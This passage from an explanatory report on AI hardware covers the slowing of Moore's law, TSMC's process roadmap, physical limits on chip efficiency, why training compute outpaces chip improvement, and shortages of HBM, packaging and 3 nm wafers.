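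Lee expected another site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, to more than double those numbers by the end of 2026, and it appears to have done so. Epoch AI now estimates its capacity at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. GPT-4's 25,000 A100s were about as fast as 7,900 H100s at 16-bit arithmetic, so by that estimate Colossus 2 equals about 190 GPT-4 clusters. It could complete some 60 GPT-4-sized runs a month if every chip worked on training at the utilisation OpenAI achieved in 2022. Lee expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be capable of more than 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027.

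## Is Moore's law ending?

Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, has slowed. Each new process node now fits 15–30% more transistors into the same area, where it once fit twice as many. Transistors have probably stopped getting cheaper, and clock speeds have changed little since about 2005. The energy needed for each operation is still falling, and physics probably allows a further hundredfold reduction.

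People use "Moore's law" for four trends that moved together until about 2005:

| Trend | Before about 2005 | By 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | Doubled about every two years | Rises 15–30% per node, with two to three years between nodes |
| Cost per transistor | Fell with every node | Probably flat or rising |
| Clock speed | Rose about 40% per node | A few gigahertz, little changed |
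| Energy per operation | Halved about every 1.5 years until 2000 | Halves every two to three years |

### What Moore predicted

Moore's law began as a forecast about cost by Gordon Moore, then research director at Fairchild Semiconductor. Every chip has some fixed costs, such as its package, and spreading those costs over more components lowers the cost of each. But adding components also makes the chip more likely to contain a defect that ruins it. The cost per component is therefore lowest at some intermediate number of components. In *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits* (1965), Moore expected this number to reach 65,000 by 1975. He had drawn a line through five points from 1959 to 1964, which showed the number doubling every year (Computer History Museum, *1965*).

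In 1975 Moore lowered the forecast to a doubling every two years. That forecast held up well. The increase from 65,000 components in 1975 to the 80 billion transistors of Nvidia's H100 in 2022 is about 20 doublings, or one every 2.3 years. But some of that growth came from larger chips, and the H100's logic die is close to the largest that a lithography machine can print.

### Why clock speeds stopped rising

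A transistor is a switch. A voltage on its gate lets current flow through a channel, and removing the voltage stops the current. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out in 1974 why smaller switches could also be faster without overheating the chip. The power that a transistor uses for switching follows this relationship:

power per transistor ∝ capacitance × voltage² × switching frequency

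Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor of 1.4 and lower the voltage by the same factor. Capacitance, the charge stored per volt, falls by a factor of 1.4, the square of the voltage falls by a factor of about 2, and the transistor can switch 1.4 times as often. The power each transistor uses is proportional to the product of these three quantities, so it halves. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so the power per area stays the same. For about thirty years, each new node therefore gave customers twice the transistors at 40% higher speed with no extra heat.

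This pattern, known as Dennard scaling, broke down because transistors never switch off completely. To run at a lower supply voltage, a transistor must also have a lower threshold, the gate voltage at which it switches on, and this lets more current leak through when it is off. Even in an ideal transistor at room temperature, lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts increases this leakage tenfold. Thinner insulation under the gate also increased leakage. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites estimates that leakage grew from 0.01% of switching power when transistors were about 1,000 nm long to 10% at the 100 nm node. Industry forecasts from the early 2000s projected that leakage would overtake switching power within the decade.

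Chipmakers avoided this mainly by no longer lowering the voltage much. It was about 1 volt in 2005 and is about 0.7 volts today. They also adopted transistors that leak less, and in one 2014 measurement, leakage was under 2% of a processor's energy use. But at a constant voltage, shrinking transistors by the same factor of 1.4 and running them 40% faster doubles the power per unit area.

Clock speeds therefore levelled off. Intel's Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, while the H100 runs at 1.83 gigahertz. AI chips get their speed by doing many calculations at once, and the H100 completes about 540,000 16-bit operations per clock cycle. This suits neural networks because most of their arithmetic is multiplications that don't depend on one another. Programs that must work step by step have benefited much less.

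### How much each new node improves

The figures in the table are TSMC's own. The speed and power columns are alternatives, since a chip can be designed to run faster at the same power or to use less power at the same speed. The "A" in the newer names stands for angstroms, which are tenths of a nanometre, so A14 is a "1.4 nm" node.

| Node | Compared with | Speed gain | Power saving | Density | Production |
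|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N3E (3 nm) | N5 (5 nm) | 18% | About a third | 1.3× | 2023 |
| N2 (2 nm) | N3E | 10–15% | 25–30% | 1.15× | Late 2025 |
| A16 | N2P, an improved N2 | 8–10% | 15–20% | 1.07–1.10× | Late 2026 or 2027 |
| N2U | N2P | 3–4% | 8–10% | 1.02–1.03× (logic only) | 2028 |
| A14 | N2 | 10–15% | 25–30% | 1.2× | 2028 |
| A13 | A14 | Not given | Not given | 6% less area | 2029 |

Multiplying TSMC's density gains for N3E, N2 and A14 gives a factor of 1.8 between N5's launch in 2020 and 2028. Doubling every two years would have given a factor of 16. These gains are for a whole chip, which TSMC assumes to be 50% logic, 30% memory and 20% analogue circuits, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils 1.4nm technology*. Logic has shrunk faster, with a 1.6-fold density gain for N3E, but its density has still grown far more slowly than doubling every two years.

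The baseline also affects how large an improvement looks. In the table, TSMC compares A14 with the original N2, but most customers will be moving from the improved N2P. A14 offers a 14% speed gain or a 23% power saving over N2P, according to *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (Shilov, 2026).

A power saving of 25–30% between late 2025 and 2028 means 10–13% more computation per joule each year. A12, a version of A14 for AI chips, is due in 2029. TSMC expects it to be 2.3 times as energy-efficient as N3P, a 3 nm node from 2024, according to IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026). That would be a faster gain, about 18% a year.

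AI chips as a whole have improved faster than this. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that computation per watt in large AI clusters rose 34% a year, almost all of it because of more efficient chips. For leading chips, Epoch AI gives a rate of roughly 40% a year but also a doubling time of 2.7 years, which works out to 29%. Its example is closer to the lower figure. Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from 2020, a gain of 32% a year. If manufacturing supplies 10–18% a year, the rest has to come from chip design, for example from giving more of the chip to arithmetic and less to control circuits.

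### Why density and cost have stalled

#### Memory cells

The logic die has its own fast memory, called SRAM, which uses six transistors to hold each bit. TSMC's SRAM cell has covered about 0.021 square micrometres since N5 went into production, and barely shrank in N3 and N2, according to 快科技's *打破8年停滞！台积电A14工艺传实现全球最小SRAM单元尺寸* (2026). A cell's transistors have to match closely, and small random differences between them matter more as the transistors shrink.

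When SRAM and analogue circuits shrink less than logic, the density of the whole chip rises less than the density of its logic. Suppose a new node doubles logic density but leaves SRAM and analogue circuits the same size. In TSMC's standard mix, logic takes up half the chip, so it would shrink to 25% of the original area while everything else still took up 50%. The chip would be three-quarters of its original size, and its density would rise by only a third.

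TSMC expects A14 to end the stall with a memory cell of less than 0.017 square micrometres, at least 19% smaller. IT之家 gives a density of 48 megabits per square millimetre for complete blocks of memory, 28% more than on N2P. The VLSI Symposium's *Technical Highlights from the 2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits* (2026) lists a 2 nm TSMC test chip that reached 37.4 megabits per square millimetre, which is consistent with those figures. But a single 28% gain in eight years is very slow.

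#### Exposure area and lithography

A lithography machine can expose a field of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres. The H100's die covers 814 square millimetres, so Nvidia could not have made it much larger. A designer who wants more transistors on a die of that size has to wait for a denser node.

The smallest feature that a machine can print in one exposure depends on its light and its optics:

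smallest feature ≈ k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The smallest feature a lithography machine can print is k times the wavelength of its light, divided by the numerical aperture. Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k is a factor of about 0.3 that depends on the process. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, so the smallest feature is about 13 nm with the standard aperture of 0.33 and about 8 nm with the 0.55 aperture of ASML's newer High-NA machines.

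High-NA machines cost nearly $400 million each, compared with about $200 million for a standard EUV machine. Their optics also halve the exposure field to 429 square millimetres, so a die the size of the H100's would need two exposures that line up almost perfectly. Chipmakers can instead print fine patterns with several passes through a standard machine, but this adds steps and chances for error. TSMC said in 2025 that it did not need High-NA for A14, while Intel has planned to use it for a competing node.

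#### Wafer prices

TSMC doesn't publish its prices, but the trade press reports around $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer and around $30,000 for a 2 nm wafer. If those prices are right, a 2 nm wafer costs 50% more and holds 15% more transistors, so each transistor costs about 30% more. The true difference could be smaller, because large customers negotiate discounts and the share of working chips usually improves as a node matures.

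IT之家 reports that wafer prices may rise by up to 20% in 2027. A 20% rise would cancel out the density gain from N2 to A14. But higher prices partly reflect scarce factory capacity, so they overstate the increase in TSMC's cost of making a transistor.

AI chips have continued to offer more computation per dollar because designers get more arithmetic out of each transistor, so cheaper computation no longer depends on cheaper transistors. Total AI compute grows much faster than computation per dollar because companies buy more chips every year.

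### How chipmakers are responding

Chipmakers have changed the shape of the transistor. In the FinFET design, which they adopted in the 2010s, the channel is a thin upright fin and the gate covers three of its sides. In the newer gate-all-around design, the channel is a stack of thin horizontal sheets and the gate surrounds each one. This gives the gate better control over the current, so the transistor leaks less when off and can run at a lower voltage. TSMC switched to gate-all-around transistors with N2, and Samsung and Intel also make them.

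Another change moves the power supply to the back of the wafer. Chips normally carry both power and signals in layers of wiring on the front. The power has to pass through all of these layers, losing voltage on the way, and its wires take up space that signals could use. With A16, TSMC delivers power from the back, straight to the transistors. A16 is otherwise much the same as N2P, so the table shows roughly how much this change helps: 8–10% more speed or 15–20% less power, and up to 10% more density.

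Large, power-hungry AI chips benefit most from TSMC's A16 process, and Nvidia will reportedly be the first customer. TSMC planned mass production for the last quarter of 2026, but Tom's Hardware reports in *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* that A16 has slipped to 2027. Both dates could be right in a sense, since IT之家 reports that TSMC will increase production around the end of 2026 and that the first products will appear about a year later.

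Chipmakers also want to stack transistors on top of each other. Logic circuits use two complementary types of transistor, which now sit side by side. Putting one above the other could in principle save almost half the area. In laboratory results presented at the VLSI Symposium in June 2026, Samsung made stacked transistors with gates 42 nm apart, and Intel built simple working circuits with gates 45 nm apart. Stacking matters because there is little room left to shrink transistors sideways. A 2022 industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite projects that the distance between gates will fall from 48 nm at the 3 nm node to only 38 nm by 2037.

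The quickest way to get more transistors is to join several dies in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have 208 billion transistors on two dies, 2.6 times as many as the H100. Each die has only 30% more transistors than the H100's single die, so most of the increase comes from adding the second die.

TSMC measures packages in reticles, where one reticle is the largest area a standard machine can expose. Its largest CoWoS packages are now 5.5 reticles, according to TSMC (2026). The company plans a 14-reticle version for 2028, with room for about ten large compute dies and 20 stacks of HBM. It also plans a 40-reticle system on a wafer for 2029.

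Chipmakers can also stack dies, which shortens the connections between them. TSMC plans to stack A14 dies from 2029, with 1.8 times as many connections per unit area as in its N2 stacks. Stacks are harder to cool because they produce more heat under the same surface. Intel has built a stacked AI processor with temperature sensors less than a quarter of a millimetre apart, which let it slow down individual hot cores. Throttling cores individually cut the time a neural-network task took by 24%.

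### How efficient chips could become

Physics sets a minimum energy for computation. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

E = k_B × T × ln 2

Here k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38e-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, or 27 °C, the limit is 2.9e-21 joules. An H100 uses about 7e-13 joules for each 16-bit operation, about 240 million times the limit. Chips can't come close to closing that gap, because each operation involves many bits and each bit needs far more than the minimum energy to be reliably distinguished from random noise.

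Ho and colleagues estimated a more realistic limit for chips that work in the ordinary way. They added up the energy that goes into switching transistors and charging wires:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

They assumed one wire per switch and gave every quantity a range:

| Quantity | Range for an ideal chip | Basis for comparison |
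|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3e-20 to 1e-18 joules | 10–350 times Landauer's limit |
| Switches per 4-bit operation | 30–3,000 | A 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, and about 10% switch at a time |
| Wire capacitance | 0.2–2 picofarads per cm | About 2 today |
| Wire length per switch | 12.5–190 nm | About 240 nm today |
| Voltage | 0.1–0.6 volts | About 0.7 today |

At the midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale, switches and wires each use about 5e-17 joules per operation. Ho and colleagues drew many random combinations from the ranges and got a central estimate for the limit of 4.7e15 4-bit operations per joule. They treat a 16-bit operation as using 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, which makes the limit 207 times the H100's efficiency. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, which gives a range of about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's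 efficiency.

Several of the assumptions are open to question:

- **Number formats.** The factor of 16 comes from the size of multiplier circuits, which grows with the square of the number of bits. In practice, halving the bits only doubles a chip's speed. Nvidia's B200 performs about 9e12 4-bit operations per joule. By the factor-of-16 rule, a 4-bit version of the older H100 would already manage 2.2e13. Compared directly with the B200, the limit is about 500 times higher, so there may be more room for improvement than Ho and colleagues calculated.
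- **Voltage.** The energy used by wires depends on the square of the voltage, and some researchers whom Ho and colleagues cite think practical chips need at least 0.5 volts. At the midpoints of the other ranges, a voltage of 0.5 would lower the limit by about 60%.
- **Memory.** The estimate covers only the wires inside the arithmetic unit. Fetching one bit from external memory takes about 5e-12 joules, so fetching a 16-bit number takes as much energy as roughly 500 multiplications or additions. Chips have to reuse each number many times to spread this cost, and a real chip would fall short of the limit unless data movement also became much cheaper.
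- **Reversible computing.** Ordinary chips throw away almost all the energy stored in a transistor each time it switches. Circuits that recover some of it could go beyond the estimate, but they would need a very different design. Ho and colleagues leave them out.

A 2 nm test chip built by TSMC suggests that circuits can get much closer to the limit than today's AI chips do. The chip combines memory and arithmetic and performs up to 2.3e14 operations per joule. If that figure refers to 4-bit numbers, the limit is only 20 times higher. But the chip works on simple whole numbers, and the figure leaves out the energy used by external memory and by the network that connects chips in a data centre.

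These limits are unlikely to matter before 2030. If efficiency improved by 30% a year from the H100's release in 2022, it would reach eight times the H100's level by 2030 and 207 times in the early 2040s. Eventually, though, a limit on efficiency would also limit how cheap computation can get. Ho and colleagues calculated that five years of electricity for an H100 cost about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's price. If chips became very cheap, electricity would become the main expense, and only cheaper power could reduce the cost much further.

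### The disagreement over whether scaling is ending

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said Moore's law was dead in September 2022 while defending the price of new graphics cards. He argued that wafers had become so expensive that customers could no longer expect twice the performance for the same money every couple of years. At a 2023 conference, Google engineer Milind Shah made a similar case with a chart in which the cost per transistor stopped falling at the 28 nm node, about a decade earlier.

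Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, replied to Huang within days that Moore's law was alive, and set a goal of a trillion transistors in one package by 2030. The Belgian research centre imec also expects progress to continue. *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the roadmap runs to a "0.3 nm" node in 2038, with stacked transistors becoming practical at "0.7 nm". The roadmap puts more weight on the size of cells, the small standard circuits from which designers build a chip. Cells can shrink even when the transistors in them don't.

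Huang, Gelsinger and imec all had something to gain from their positions. Huang sells chip designs and was justifying a price increase, Gelsinger was trying to win manufacturing customers, and imec develops new processes with chipmakers. The evidence mostly supports Huang on cost. It also supports imec's view that density will continue to rise, but TSMC's plans up to 2029 would not bring back a doubling every two years.

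Gelsinger's goal of a trillion transistors in one package could be reached without shrinking transistors any further. TSMC's planned package for 2028 has room for about ten large dies, and ten dies like those in Blackwell would have a trillion transistors in total. They would use five times as much silicon as a Blackwell chip, so reaching the goal this way would not make each transistor any cheaper.

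## Why does AI compute grow faster than chips improve?

AI compute grows faster than chips improve because developers use more chips in each training run and run them for longer. If chips double in speed every two years while training compute grows fourfold a year, then after six years chips are 8 times as fast but training compute is about 4,100 times as large, so a factor of about 500 has to come from something other than faster chips. Better transistors account for fairly little of even the eightfold gain in speed.

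### Speed, number of chips and training time

Epoch AI measured how fast each part grew from 2018 on, using models that ranked in the top ten by training compute. Brackets show the 10th to 90th percentile range, and the last column shows each rate compounded over six years.

| Part | Growth per year | Over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× (1.36–1.48) | 8× |
| Number of chips | 1.69× (1.50–1.91) | 23× |
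| Length of the run | 1.53× (1.37–1.71) | 13× |
| The three rates multiplied | 3.65× | 2,300× |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17× (3.74–4.62) | 5,300× |

The three rates multiply to less than the direct measurement because some models lack at least one of the three figures. Among models with all three, the product grew 4.27-fold a year, which agrees well with the direct measurement. Utilisation may have added another 1.1-fold a year, but only 22 models had an estimate. Meta reached about 40% utilisation on Llama 3.1 405B, so even perfect utilisation would provide only a one-time gain of 2.5-fold.

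Using more chips contributed the most to the growth in compute. Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* compares a Google model trained on 800 chips in 2016 with Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,384 in 2024.

### Spending and price-performance

Growth in compute is also the product of growth in spending and growth in the computation that a dollar buys. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) multiplies spending growth of 2.6-fold a year by a 1.35-fold gain per dollar to get 3.5-fold growth in compute. Epoch AI's rates from November 2026 are higher, with training costs growing 3.5-fold a year and performance per dollar 1.49-fold, which together give 5.2-fold growth in compute.

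The 1.49 figure is an average over all the AI chips that companies bought between 2023 and 2025, adjusted for inflation. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 1.36 to 1.66. It counts an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one, so a chip doesn't score better just by using shorter numbers. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled annually as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40% a year, near the bottom of the range.

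Chip speeds have risen faster than chip prices. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, but it is roughly 200 times as fast by Epoch AI's measure.

Some of the variation in performance per dollar comes from profit margins rather than technology. Google's TPU v6e offers nearly six times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100, but Epoch AI bases that comparison on what Google pays its manufacturing partners for the TPU and what customers pay Nvidia for the H100. The H100's price includes Nvidia's profit margin, which explains part of the difference. Developers who switched to chips with lower margins would get more compute for their money without any improvement in the chips.

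### How much comes from better transistors

Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, has broken down the speed gains of the company's chips, which he puts at 5,000-fold in total between 2012 and the Blackwell generation (Dally 2026, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*). He gives no figure for complex instructions in that talk, so the table uses the one from Dally (2023), *Hardware for Deep Learning*, which covers chips up to the H100.

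| Source of the gain | Factor | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers (32-bit to 4-bit) | 32× | 5.0 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 3.6 |
| Better manufacturing (28 nm to 4 nm) | 3× | 1.6 |
| Skipping zeros in the model (sparsity) | 2× | 1.0 |
| Two dies in one package | 2× | 1.0 |
| Total | 4,800× | 12.2 |

Complex instructions helped because a chip uses energy to fetch and decode each instruction before it does any arithmetic. On the older chips, this overhead took about 30 picojoules, twenty times as much as the single multiplication and addition that followed. In 2017 Nvidia added an instruction that multiplies two small matrices and adds up the results, a total of 128 operations. The chip now fetches and decodes one instruction for all of them.

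Better manufacturing made Nvidia's chips three times as fast over twelve years, a gain of about 10% a year. On average, each two-year generation was about four times as fast as the last, and better transistors contributed a factor of about 1.2. The latest generation fits this pattern, with Blackwell's advertised speed about five times the H100's. Dally credited manufacturing with a cumulative gain of 2.5× up to the H100 and 3× up to Blackwell, so it contributed about 1.2× to the latest step. Nearly all the rest comes from 4-bit numbers and the second die.

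This breakdown probably understates the contribution of transistors. Dally bases the 32× gain from shorter numbers on the energy per multiplication, but halving the bits usually only doubles a chip's speed. Going from 32 bits to 4 would then give 8×, leaving a factor of four unexplained. Chips with more transistors and a higher power draw could explain it, but the list has no separate line for either. Even if the whole factor came from transistors, they would account for fewer than four of the twelve doublings.

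A training run also gets less than the advertised 5,000×. Engineers use sparsity by setting half of a trained model's weights to zero and retraining the rest, so the factor of two from sparsity mostly helps with running models rather than training them. The second die does speed up training, but adding it is more like using a second chip than improving the first.

### The largest training run so far

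Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold. That is faster than the 4.17-fold rate in the first table, which starts earlier and includes other kinds of models. Over six years, fivefold annual growth multiplies compute by about 15,600. Chips that double in speed every two years would account for a factor of eight, leaving a factor of nearly 2,000 to explain.

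The largest training run with a public estimate is still the one for xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5e26 FLOP, or 24 times as much as GPT-4. Grok 3, released a few months earlier, used only slightly less, at 4.6e26 by Epoch AI's estimate. Estimates for other companies are much less certain. Epoch AI labels its figure of 1.5e26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 "speculative" and gives a range of 5e25 to 2e26.

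xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. Fivefold annual growth since then would put the record at about 5e27 FLOP by December 2026. A run that large would be hard to fit on existing hardware. Colossus 2, the largest known data centre, could perform about 4e27 FLOP in three months of 16-bit training if every chip worked on one model at the utilisation OpenAI achieved with GPT-4. Training in 8-bit could double that, but any run that has already finished must have started when the site was smaller.

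The largest training run by late 2026 was therefore probably between 1e27 and 3e27 FLOP, though no developer has published a number to confirm this. Companies may also have made their final runs smaller than they could have. Josh You of Epoch AI told the AI publication Transformer that companies were putting a lot of compute into experiments to find better training methods (*Where have the really big AI models gone?*).

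One sign that larger runs resumed in 2026 is a faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss. OpenAI has published this loss for 13 of its models, measured on a private set of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Much larger runs could have caused this, but so could better training methods or data, and the loss figures aren't enough to tell which.

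### What better chips save

In 2024 Epoch AI calculated how much power a training run of 2e29 FLOP would need in 2030. This is about 5,000 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, whose 16,000 chips needed 27 megawatts. Scaling up the power by the same factor gives 135 gigawatts (GW), more than a quarter of the 477 GW that the United States generated on average in 2023. Epoch AI expected three changes to reduce this:

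| Change | Power divided by | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| None: same chips, 16-bit numbers, 72 days | | 135 GW |
| Run lasts three times as long | 3 | 45 GW |
| 8-bit numbers replace 16-bit | 2 | 22 GW |
| Chips become four times as efficient | 4 | 6 GW |

Without the gain in chip efficiency, the run would need about 22 GW. Without either that gain or the switch to 8-bit, it would need 45 GW. A longer run uses the same total electricity spread over more days, so the developer needs fewer chips and power plants at one time.

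The fourfold efficiency gain assumes that chips do 28% more computation per watt each year. If they have followed that trend since Llama 3.1's release in July 2024, they are already about 1.8 times as efficient. If efficiency stopped improving today, the 2030 run would need about 12 GW instead of 6 GW. If chip design stopped improving but better manufacturing continued to raise efficiency by 10–18% a year, the rate implied by TSMC's plans, the run would need 7–9 GW.

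A stall in chip progress would also make compute growth more expensive. When a dollar buys 49% more performance each year, a developer can increase compute fivefold in a year by spending 3.4 times as much. If performance per dollar stopped improving, spending would have to grow fivefold too. After three years, the same training run would cost 3.3 times as much as it would have with continued progress.

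If chips stopped improving, AI compute would therefore not suddenly stop growing. Developers could still buy more chips and build more power plants, but each further increase would cost more than it does now. A developer whose spending kept growing 3.4-fold a year would increase its compute 3.4-fold a year instead of fivefold. Whether enough power, chips and money will be available by 2030 is a separate question.

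### When the one-time gains run out

Developers can't repeat some of these gains indefinitely. Complex instructions, for example, can save little more energy. Instruction overhead in Nvidia's current chips is only about 11% of the energy spent on arithmetic, so eliminating it would save about a tenth of the energy used by both.

Shortening numbers further can still improve chips, but not by much. A 4-bit number can take only 16 different values, so Nvidia's format, NVFP4, gives every group of 16 numbers its own scale factor to fit those values to the data. The scale factor takes 8 bits, which adds half a bit to each number. Most numbers in a neural network are close to zero, so cutting off a few extreme ones also helps by leaving more of the 16 values for the rest. Dally says this makes 4 bits almost as accurate as 6.

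A 2-bit number has only four possible values, so these methods would have far fewer values to work with. Dally thinks chips can go well below 4 bits but expects the next step to be harder than the earlier ones. If 4-bit training spreads as slowly as earlier formats did, developers will have achieved most of the available gain by 2028 or 2029, unless researchers find a way to train reliably with even fewer bits.

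Longer runs may reach their limit sooner. A developer that starts a run early gets more computing time before a given release date, but has to commit to older training methods and chips. Epoch AI assumes that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result threefold each year, and that chips offer 1.35 times as much performance per dollar. Waiting a year would then make each day of training worth 3 × 1.35, or about 4.05, times as much. For a run lasting d years and ending on a fixed date:

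value of the run ∝ d × 4.05^(−d)

This is highest when d is 1 ÷ ln 4.05, or 0.71 years, which matches Epoch AI's estimate of 8.6 months (90% range 6.1 to 14.2). An 18-month run would be worth about the same as a three-month one. If methods improved sixfold a year, at the top of Epoch AI's range, the best length would be less than six months. The limit could be longer if developers can add new chips or adopt better methods during a run.

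Training runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and on that trend they will reach the limit around May 2027. The 90% range runs from August 2025 to September 2029, so some developers may already have reached the limit. If the other sources of growth continued at the same pace, growth in training compute would then slow from fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster.

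Leading developers' demand for chips is already growing faster than the supply. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded faster by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI expects they could hold a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on how many chips the industry can make.

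## Which components limit how many AI chips can be made?

The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), advanced packaging and 3 nm logic dies limits how many AI chips companies can make. Packaging was the tightest constraint in late 2024 and early 2025. HBM took its place during 2025, and logic became a serious constraint in 2026. By late 2026 all three were short, and SK hynix, one of the three HBM makers, had effectively sold everything it could make through 2029.

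An AI chip needs all three components, so output depends on whichever runs out first:

finished chips = the smallest of (chips the dies allow, chips the HBM allows, chips the packaging allows)

Suppose there are enough dies for 12 million chips, enough packaging for 10 million and enough HBM for 9 million. Companies can then finish 9 million chips. A third more HBM would be enough for 12 million, but output would rise only to 10 million because packaging would run out first.

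### From packaging to memory to logic

Four US chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, but Epoch AI has collected analysts' estimates. The last column compares the midpoints of the ranges, and the figure for 2026 is a forecast.

| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month | Growth over the year |
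|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6× |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9× |
| 2026 | 90,000–110,000 | 1.4× |

As packaging capacity grew, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the tighter constraint. Designers released chips with much more HBM, and by the second half of 2025 the four companies were using nearly all of the world's supply. That included memory that might have gone to China before the United States restricted HBM sales there in December 2024. Some customers reportedly offered to pay for new SK hynix production lines, including the lithography machines.

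The supply of logic chips tightened in 2026 because most leading AI chips moved to the same process node. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's latest TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 all use TSMC's 3 nm process, as do many of the processors and networking chips used alongside them. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) estimated in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that AI would take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. They think TSMC reacted late. The AI boom began at the end of 2022, but TSMC's yearly investment didn't pass its earlier peak until 2025.

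In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues described packaging as tight but easing, since TSMC had no reason to build more packaging capacity than its wafer supply could fill. Four months later TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that packaging was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. So packaging had either become a constraint again or never stopped being one for some customers.

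### How Epoch AI measured the components

Chip designers don't publish how many wafers or how much memory they use. Epoch AI estimated it for 2025 in four steps:

1. It estimated how many chips of each type the four companies sold, mainly from their revenue. For Nvidia and AMD it added chips and parts in their inventories, which had already used up components.
2. It converted the chips into components, using the size of each die, the number of dies that fit on a wafer, the share that work and the gigabytes of HBM per chip.
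3. It estimated the world's supply of each component. It shifted the dates back by 8 to 16 weeks, depending on the component, to allow for manufacturing time.
4. It divided use by supply. Many inputs are uncertain, so a computer simulation drew each one at random from a plausible range, calculated the shares and repeated this many times.

The supply of logic wafers can be estimated from TSMC's accounts. In the fourth quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers. At about $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers. TSMC has roughly 90% of the world's capacity, so the world total was about 445,000. SemiAnalysis, the firm that Chiam and colleagues work for, estimated TSMC's total at 385,000, 4% lower than the figure derived here.

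The study found that the four companies used over 90% of CoWoS capacity and over 90% of HBM by value, but only about 12% of the logic wafers made on 3–5 nm nodes. These figures cover the components used in chips produced throughout 2025. Epoch AI's later post puts the four companies' share of CoWoS at 80–85% after TSMC's expansion during 2025. The later estimates are also quarterly and assume a shorter delay for logic, so part of the difference may come from the method.

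A high share doesn't by itself prove that a component was scarce. Hardly anyone except AI companies buys HBM, so their share would be high even in a glut. The CoWoS figure is better evidence because Epoch AI calculated it as a share of TSMC's estimated capacity rather than its sales, so a figure above 90% means the packaging lines had little spare capacity. For HBM, the suppliers' statements that they had sold out are better evidence of scarcity than the share.

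Epoch AI's figures leave out inventories for Google and Amazon, so they probably underestimate what the two companies used. Epoch AI also has to infer chip numbers from revenue, which is hardest when a company is selling two generations of chip at once.

By the end of 2025, HBM made up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from half at the start of 2024. The four companies spent about $22 billion on chip components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for around $20 billion of the increase. Their HBM spending grew by more than the entire HBM market, which went from about $18 billion to $35 billion, because they also took a larger share of that market.

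### Why logic was easier to get, and why that is changing

AI companies can get more of a component in two ways. They can wait for suppliers to build new capacity, or they can take over capacity that other customers use now. The second is quicker, but the share they already have limits how far it can go:

largest possible increase without new capacity = 1 ÷ current share

| Component | AI's share | Largest possible increase |
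|---|---|---|
| 3–5 nm logic, 2025 | 12% | 8× |
| 3 nm logic, 2026 | Just under 60% | 1.7× |
| 3 nm logic, 2027 | 86% | 1.2× |
| HBM, 2025 | Over 90% | Less than 1.1× |

The rows are not fully comparable because the first and last cover only the four designers' AI chips, while the figures for 3 nm logic also include server processors and networking chips. In 2025 AI companies could have doubled their logic supply by taking about an eighth of the wafers from makers of phones, PCs and other devices. By 2027 they will have taken most of the available 3 nm wafers, so further growth will need new factories or a move to 2 nm.

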